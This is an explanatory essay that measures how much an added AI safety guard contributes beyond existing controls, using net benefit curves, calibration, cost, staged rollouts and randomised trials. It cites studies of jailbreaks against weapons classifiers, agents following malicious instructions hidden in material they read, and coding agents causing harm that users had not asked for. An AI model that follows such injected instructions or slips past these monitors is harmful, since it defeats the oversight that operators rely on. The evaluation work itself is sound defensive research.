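People will disagree about p, so Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit over a range of its values. Each arrangement of controls gets its own curve, as do blocking nothing and blocking everything. Blocking nothing always has a net benefit of zero, while blocking everything catches all the harm but also turns away every legitimate customer. The table gives points on the curves for the invented service, in catches per million requests.

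| p | False alarms worth one catch | Existing stack | Stack plus guard | Block only if both flag | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 900 | 960 | 890 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 898 | 949 | 889 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 890 | 905 | 885 | −4,020 |
| 1% | 99 | 880 | 849 | 880 | −9,091 |
| 5% | 19 | 795 | 381 | 838 | −51,579 |

Blocking every request is better than using the stack with the guard only if p is below about 0.004%, meaning that one missed harmful request is worse than about 24,700 wrongly blocked requests. An operator who would turn away only 19 customers to stop one harmful request should block only what both controls flag.

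The operator should choose a reasonable range for p before looking at the curves. In a study of 740 men recommended for a prostate biopsy, the 2008 paper put the plausible range at 10% to 40%. Throughout that range, a prediction model had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone or no one, so the exact value of p did not matter. The choice about the guard is equally clear if the plausible range is 0.1% to 0.5%, but not if it is 0.5% to 1%. The 2019 guide warns against finding the threshold where a model does best and then recommending it.

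The same calculation can compare the guard with cheaper alternatives. Lowering the old filter's threshold until it raised the same 9,000 extra false alarms would stop 45 more harmful requests. At a p of 0.5%, the net gain from this change is almost exactly zero, compared with 15 catches for the guard. The 95% interval for the guard's extra catches ran from about 50 to 69, which gives a net gain of 5 to 24 if the number of false alarms is accurate.

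Gains at different values of p are hard to compare. In *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, Millard and Flach (2025) point out that the unit of net benefit changes with the threshold. The guard's loss at 1% looks twice as large as its gain at 0.5% when both are measured in catches (31 against 15), but the two are nearly equal when measured in wrongly blocked requests (3,060 against 2,940). An operator can use net benefit to choose between controls at one value of p, but should not average it across different values.

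### Scores that are not probabilities

Millard and Flach also note that the method assumes calibrated scores, so that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of harm. Guards' scores are often not calibrated. Suppose a developer trained a guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. At a base rate of 0.1%, a request that scores 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful. An operator who wants to block requests with at least a 0.5% chance of harm should set the guard's threshold at about 0.83, because a threshold of 0.005 would block far too many harmless requests.

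Hoessly shows how such errors can make a control worse than having no control. When scores are too high, the control flags many low-risk cases, and the share of flagged cases that are harmful can fall below p. The AUROC would not reveal this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Scores that are too low can also do harm. In an example from the 2019 guide, a patient with a 40% risk of cancer is told the risk is 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

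Defenders of net benefit can reply that a measure of usefulness ought to penalise bad thresholds, since real users would suffer from them. Calibration matters when the operator sets thresholds from scores, but it doesn't affect the +15 and −31, which come from counting the guard's actual verdicts. Millard and Flach suggest plotting the best net benefit any threshold could achieve beside the actual curve, because the gap shows how much recalibration alone could gain. If the old filter has a large gap, the operator should recalibrate it before paying for a guard.

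### Harms of different severity

Net benefit counts every catch equally, although stopping a request for help with a nerve agent matters more than stopping a request for a fake parking permit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, show that pooling unequal catches can reverse a conclusion. If a catch is worth k₁ in one group and k₂ in another, the true gain is proportional to

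n₁k₁ΔNB₁ + n₂k₂ΔNB₂

where n is the size of each group and ΔNB is its change in net benefit. The usual calculation leaves out k₁ and k₂.

Their real example is SCORE2, a heart-risk calculator that doctors could use to decide who gets cholesterol-lowering drugs. At a threshold of 3%, its net benefit compared with treating everyone was 0.0016 lower for men and 0.0035 higher for women, so its overall net benefit was higher. That conclusion would reverse if a true positive were worth more than 2.16 times as much in men as in women. The drugs reduced major vascular events by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87, so the conclusion held by a modest margin.

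Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the problem. They note that unequal values cannot reverse the total if every group's net benefit changes in the same direction, and that proper recalibration should remove a loss like the one in men. However, a buyer may lack the data to recalibrate.

An AI operator can avoid pooling by giving each kind of harm its own exchange rate. Suppose 59 of the guard's 60 extra catches are requests for help with fraud, and the operator would accept 100 false alarms to stop each one. The other is a request for help with a biological weapon, for which it would accept 10,000. In units of wrongly blocked requests, the guard is worth

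59 × 100 + 1 × 10,000 − 9,000 = 6,900

If the operator valued the weapons catch at 1,000 false alarms, the result would be −2,100. Two operators could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to deploy the guard. Better testing would not resolve this, because they disagree about the value of one catch a day.

### Rare disasters

The figure of 10,000 is largely a guess. It depends on how much damage an attack would do and on the chance that answering one request leads to an attack. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs $1 and an attack would cost $10 billion. If one answered request in a million led to an attack, stopping a request would be worth $10,000. If the chance were one in 100 million, it would be worth $100, and the guard would no longer be worth adding. No operator could use its logs to tell which probability is right, because an attack would be unlikely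 at either rate, even over years of traffic.

The operator can still calculate the break-even chance of an attack, which at these costs is about one in 3.2 million per answered request. The guard is worthwhile if the chance is higher. Specialists may be able to judge whether it is, even if they can't estimate the chance precisely. An operator that leaves the guard out without putting a number on the disaster is still acting as though the chance were lower.

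A narrower control can make the estimate less important. If a guard that covered only biological weapons caught the same request with 50 false alarms, it would be worth adding at either probability. When net benefit gives an unclear answer, the 2019 guide recommends a fuller decision analysis that estimates benefits, harms and costs separately.

### Delay, reviewers and refused users

The net benefit calculated so far leaves out the cost of running the control. The 2019 guide subtracts a "test harm", which is one divided by the largest number of people one would test to find a single case if the test were perfect. If an operator would screen at most 100,000 requests to stop one harmful request, the test harm is 10 catches per million requests. At a p of 0.5%, this reduces the guard's gain from 15 to 5. If the limit were 50,000 requests, the test harm would be 20, and the gain would become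 a loss of 5.

Some of these costs are easy to estimate. Screening a million requests with Qwen3Guard would cost $129 one at a time or $4 in batches, at the prices Waibl and colleagues measured. Each check takes 0.19 seconds, so a million would add about 53 hours of waiting across all users, unless the guard ran while the target model was writing its answer.

Human review costs far more. If people spent one minute on each of the guard's 9,060 additional flags, they would need 151 hours a day, or about two and a half hours per extra catch. The added work could also tire reviewers enough to cancel the gain. If they already review the existing stack's flags, and fatigue makes them overlook 7% of the 900 harmful requests among those flags, they would miss 63 requests that they used to stop, which is more than the 60 the guard adds.

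The harm from a refusal also depends on who receives it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guards on medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and ShieldGemma 1.3%. Correct blocks had a drawback too, because the guards returned a standard refusal before the target model could write one that addressed the person's situation.

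In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured refusals for a complete system. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement, to protect a small Qwen model. One version blocked every request that Jev scored at 0.5 or higher.

| System | Harmful requests answered, of 720 | Harmless requests refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 527 | 3 |
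| Block requests scoring 0.5 or more | 17 | 27 |
| Block only at 0.9 or more | 47 | 4 |
| Same, and check answers to requests scoring 0.3 to 0.9 | 40 | 10 |

The answer check in the last row stopped seven more harmful answers and six more harmless ones, or about one false alarm per catch. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the same error rates would mean about 2,500 false alarms per catch. That figure is probably too high, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest and were written to sound dangerous. If only 2% of an operator's harmless requests were like them and the check never blocked the rest, the figure would be about 50. The counts are also small, and Qwen refuses few requests on its own.

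### Cheap probes before expensive classifiers

A new control can also pay for itself by reducing the cost of existing ones. Suppose the operator already runs the guard on every request for $129 a day. Adding a probe that sends the guard only the most suspicious 5.5% of requests loses one of the guard's 60 extra catches, so the probe has negative incremental value if only catches are counted. But it cuts the guard's bill to about $7, so it is worth having unless stopping that one request is worth more than $122. The operator could instead spend the original $129 a day on a second-stage classifier that costs 18 times as much per request as the guard.

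Cunningham and colleagues report costs for four generations of Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-related jailbreaks. Their "exchange classifier" evaluates the answer together with the request. They count a jailbreak as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
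|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system in the third row was about as hard to jailbreak as the exchange classifier and cost 5.4 times less. Screening accounts for only part of that saving, because the newer second-stage classifier cut the cost threefold by itself. Replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe then cut the cost another eightfold. The first published version of these safeguards added about 23% to the cost of running the model. If the system in the first row also added about 23%, the final system would add less than 1%.

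The improvement in safety is less certain than the saving. Attackers found two serious jailbreaks against the exchange classifier, five against the two-stage system and one against the final system. With so few, the differences in rate could easily be due to chance. The final system also refused about 140 more requests per million than the one before it, though some of those refusals may have been correct. The probe also contributes to detection, because the final score combines its output with the classifier's. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the two together did better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

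*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system passes requests that a probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the system had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the two did about equally well. The savings helped persuade Google to use probes in its public Gemini services. However, Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

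Their measure of error explicitly trades false alarms against missed attacks. It is a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false positives for harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests far outnumber attacks, a single miss can count for much more than a single false alarm, even though the weight on misses is a tenth as large. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms in ordinary traffic. If 0.001% are, it counts as much as about 10,000. An operator who copied the weights could therefore adopt a trade-off it never intended.

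Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the chosen thresholds let too many attacks through. They published both sets of results. With a weight of 5, Flash used alone had the lowest error of any single classifier. With a weight of 1, the same verdicts put it eighth of 15, and a probe that missed 92% of attacks in very long prompts came third.

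## Testing the control in use

Net benefit counts every harmful request a control stops as harm prevented. This may not hold in a running service, because a blocked user can ask again or go elsewhere, and a reviewer can overlook a correct flag. The operator therefore also needs evidence from the service itself.

### Why better accuracy may not improve outcomes

In 1991 Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury sorted the evidence for a diagnostic test into six levels. Each level has a rough counterpart for an AI-specific safety control.

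| Level | Question about a medical test | Question about a guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Is the image clear? | Does the guard return a verdict in time? |
| 2. Accuracy | What are its sensitivity and specificity? | What are its recall and false positive rate? |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change the doctor's estimate? | Does a flag tell the operator anything new? |
| 4. Treatment | Does it change the treatment? | Does the service stop more harmful requests? |
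| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients healthier? | Does less harm occur? |
| 6. Society | Is it worth its cost to society? | Is it worth its cost to users and the public? |

Success at one level makes success at the next possible but does not guarantee it. Gao cites work in which a critic model with an AUROC of 0.94 made an agent less successful once the critic could intervene.

Medicine has some direct evidence on this. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic...*, found 27 randomised trials in which some doctors used a scoring rule and others did not. The results were mixed. In five trials on sore throats, the rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. In three trials on feverish children, they did not improve care. The Ottawa Ankle Rules, which tell doctors when to X-ray an injured ankle, cut X-ray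 requests from 99% to 76% of patients when doctors used them during the examination. In another trial, staff applied the same rules when patients arrived to decide who went straight to X-ray, and the number of requests did not change.

The evidence is also weak. Only three of the 27 trials had a patient outcome as their main measure. Sanders and colleagues judged 20 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least three of six respects.

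A medical test affects a patient only through a series of steps. Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017), in *Research waste in diagnostic trials*, list four: someone performs the test, uses the result to reach a diagnosis, chooses a treatment and delivers it. Only five of the 103 trials they reviewed described all four steps for both groups of patients. Evaluations of guards can also leave out what follows a flag, which might be a refusal, a warning, a human review or a banned account. The same recall would prevent different amounts of harm in each case.

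### Replaying logged traffic

The easiest but weakest design is to run the new control on stored requests and compare its decisions with what the existing controls did at the time. This estimates how many past requests the new control would have flagged and puts no user at risk. It is impractical if the operator keeps no logs or has promised users not to reuse them.

A replay can show which actions a control would have blocked, but not what would have happened next. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a control at OpenAI that approves or denies a coding agent's riskier actions. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval and the control denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

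Logged decisions can also be poor labels, because users may approve actions without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. OpenAI's control approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved themselves, which suggests few false alarms, and some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct denials.

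Harmful cases are scarce in logs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions and found a false positive rate of 0.4%, but had only 52 real harmful actions to test it on. The classifier missed 17% of these, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases instead, because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's internal traffic.

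An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate. On 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142). The ambiguity probably explains much of the difference from 17%. But 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, because the system allows some actions, such as file edits within a project, without checking them. Replaying actions through the classifier alone would not have revealed this gap.

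### Running the control silently

An operator can instead run the control on live traffic and record its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month from 1 December 2025 and measured a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers. This method estimates what the control would flag in current traffic and reveals delays and timeouts under real load. Once people have labelled a sample, the operator can fill in the table of requests flagged by the stack, the guard, both or neither. Cunningham and colleagues published only the total flag rate, which does not show how much harm the older safeguards would have let through.

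Users never encounter a silent control, so the operator can't learn how they would react to it. Answering a request for help with a weapon after the control has flagged it is also an ethical problem. For the most serious harms, the operator should act on flags from the first day and run the control silently only for other harms.

### Rolling the control out in stages

In a staggered rollout, the operator turns the control on for one group of customers at a time and compares the groups that have it with those still waiting. This estimates the control's effect on outcomes such as harmful answers delivered or legitimate tasks completed. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial when the order is random. Without a random order, the operator might start with its easiest customers and mistake their good behaviour for the control's effect.

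The waiting groups matter because a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* covers one such comparison. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer undesired replies in sensitive conversations on production traffic after an update that changed the default model, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added prompts to take breaks. The figure does not isolate the effect of any one change.

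When users choose whether to use a control, those who choose it may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the comparison. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, that would lower the auto-mode percentage even if serious harm was equally common in both modes.

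A staggered rollout works badly with only a few large customers, since one unusual customer can determine the result. Delaying a control known to prevent severe harm is also hard to justify. But if engineers can only install the control gradually anyway, choosing the order at random adds no further delay.

### Random assignment

The strongest design randomly assigns accounts to either the existing controls alone or the existing controls plus the new one. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance is then due to the new control. The operator should assign whole accounts instead of single requests, because otherwise a user could repeat a blocked request and land in the group without the new control.

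No published trial appears to have randomly applied or withheld a safeguard on a deployed AI model. The closest examples come from content moderation. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the filter hid a comment only after someone had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, a classifier scored each post as soon as it appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited, how much they posted or how many offensive posts they wrote. The second filter therefore succeeded at sparing readers offensive posts, but not at improving behaviour.

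*MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes a two-week randomised test on a video platform, comparing a new model for detecting copied videos with the model already in use. The new model reduced the rate of copied-video views by 2.5% and had no significant effect on how long people stayed. Comparing against the existing model is right for a replacement, and the small gain shows why a trial without the existing control would have been misleading.

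In Nextdoor's first trial, people entered the trial only when they opened a discussion that contained a comment the filter would hide. An operator could similarly run the guard on every request and randomise only those that the guard flags and the stack passes, since the guard makes no difference to the others. In a related medical design called randomised disclosure, every patient has the test, but doctors see the results for only some. Nine of the 103 trials that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues reviewed used this design.

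Operators should not randomise whether flagged requests for help with weapons get answered. For severe harms, they can apply the control to everyone and randomise something less dangerous, such as the wording of refusals. Misusers with several accounts can also distort the test by moving from protected accounts to unprotected ones, which raises harm in the comparison group and makes the control look more effective than it is.

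### Two controlled comparisons of coding agents

No randomised trial is available, but two tests outside live services let us calculate how much a control adds. In the first, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt, and the researchers compared the tester's decision with the classifier's. The following table is based on the published totals.

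| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Replacing the testers with the classifier would stop 794 more dangerous commands. Adding the classifier to human approval would catch 800 of the 910 that people approved, a conditional recall of 88%. Adding human approval to the classifier would catch 6 of the 116 that the classifier would miss, or 5%. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. The comparison includes no safe commands, so it does not measure false alarms. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the concern that frequent alarms wear reviewers out.

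The second test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, used 72 scenarios with malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The testers ran each scenario ten times.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models, with auto mode | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude with auto mode had the better final result, but Auto-review added far more to the existing controls. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points, while auto mode could reduce it by at most 0.09 points because the Claude models already resisted nearly every attack. Auto mode might add more against attacks that the models resist less well. The comparison may also favour Claude, since the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, and its successors may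 have learned to resist similar ones.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the operator of the invented service wants to estimate the guard's conditional recall, which is really 60%, to within 10 percentage points. For a proportion c and a margin of error d, the usual formula for 95% confidence gives

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d² = 3.84 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.01 ≈ 92

The sample has to include 92 harmful requests that the existing stack missed. The stack misses one in ten harmful requests, so the operator needs about 920 of them. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding that many takes about 920,000 randomly sampled requests. The service receives that many in a day, but people would need more than 15,000 hours to label them at one minute each. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many requests.

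Stratified sampling reduces the review work. Reviewers check a larger share of the suspicious requests than of the rest, then reweight the results, as they do when estimating harm in unflagged traffic. A cheap screening model with a low threshold for flagging can divide the large group of requests that neither control flags into more and less suspicious ones. The table covers only requests that the stack lets through, and assumes that the screening model finds 36 of the 40 harmful requests that the guard misses.

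| Group | Requests per day | Harmful per day | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 9,060 | 60 | 21,000 |
| Only the screening model flags | 10,000 | 36 | 25,000 |
| Neither flags | 978,042 | 4 | 84,000 |

These 130,000 reviews, drawn from three days of logs, give about the same margin of error as 920,000 random ones. The smaller sample is enough only if the last group contains almost no harmful requests, which is hard to confirm. Reviewers would probably find none among the 84,000 sampled from that group, but the whole group could still contain up to about 35 a day. Conditional recall could then be as low as 46%.

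A trial that randomises accounts needs more data, because requests from the same person resemble each other. Sanders and colleagues used the standard correction for trials that randomise groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of requests per account, and the intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike requests from the same account are. With 20 requests per account and an ICC of 0.05, the trial needs almost twice as many requests as it would if they were independent.

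### When misusers adapt

People who misuse an AI service can change what they do when it adds a guard. Any added benefit measured in the first week may therefore shrink later, even if the guard and the other controls stay the same.

False alarms may not fall along with the extra catches, because ordinary users have no reason to change their behavior. Suppose the guard's 60 extra catches a day halve every 90 days. Over a year it would stop about 7,300 extra harmful requests instead of 21,900, and by the end it would raise about 2,500 false alarms per extra catch instead of 150. For an operator with a threshold probability of 0.5%, the guard is worth keeping only while it adds more than about 45 catches a day, and it would fall below that after about five weeks.

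The control may also catch less misuse because some misusers have given up, which would be a good result. The operator can distinguish this from missed misuse only by checking whether harm in the unflagged traffic has risen. Deterrence probably depends on whether people notice the control. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier study of Facebook in which removing a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely, while quietly filtering it had no significant effect. People see when an AI model refuses their request, but a replay or silent running shows them no refusals, so neither can measure how they respond.

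Regular testing with new attacks can show when a control needs updating. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

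The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* includes reassessment as one of five steps. Under these principles, developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which misusers they have in mind, list the safeguards they plan to use, and gather evidence that these work, which outsiders either produce or check. They then plan regular reassessments and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on these steps. It sets out an argument that safeguards keep risk below a specified level, because without one, the results of attack exercises are hard to connect to decisions.

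These steps address whether the safeguards together are sufficient, so a developer could follow them all without measuring what any one safeguard adds. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closer to a deployer's question. It recommends reporting separate results for each major deployment configuration, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also notes that current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

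### What to fix in advance and report

STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for medical studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its extension for AI-based tests, STARD-AI, adds details about the data, the model and its evaluation. In *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose eight further items for studies that will inform spending decisions. Several apply directly to layered safeguards, including the test's role beside existing tests, the rule for combining their results, the correlation between them, and the cost of running the test. Xie, Guo and colleagues also ask for accuracy over time when the test is AI-based.

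Published comparisons of medical tests often omit the numbers needed to calculate an increment. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 studies that compared two or more tests. In 90 of them, the same patients had more than one test, but only nine of those 90 published the table showing how often the tests agreed among people with and without the disease. Without that table, a reader cannot calculate conditional recall. Of the 100 studies, 59 did not explain how they compared accuracy, and 64 gave no measure of uncertainty for the comparison.

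For an AI control, an evaluator can fix the choices in the first column before seeing any results and publish the matching figures afterwards.

| Fix in advance | Report afterwards |
|---|---|
| The existing stack, and whether the control replaces, precedes or joins it | Versions of every model and rule in the stack, with dates |
| Threshold, and what happens after a flag | Blocked, escalated and allowed cases, including timeouts |
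| Which cases count as harmful, and who decides | How many cases people reviewed in each group, and how often they disagreed |
| Smallest worthwhile gain and largest acceptable number of false alarms | Cases flagged by the stack, the control, both and neither, separately for harmful and harmless traffic |
| Sample size and length of the test | Conditional recall and added false alarms, with intervals |
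| Date of the next test, and the result that would lead to removing the control | The same figures for each later period |
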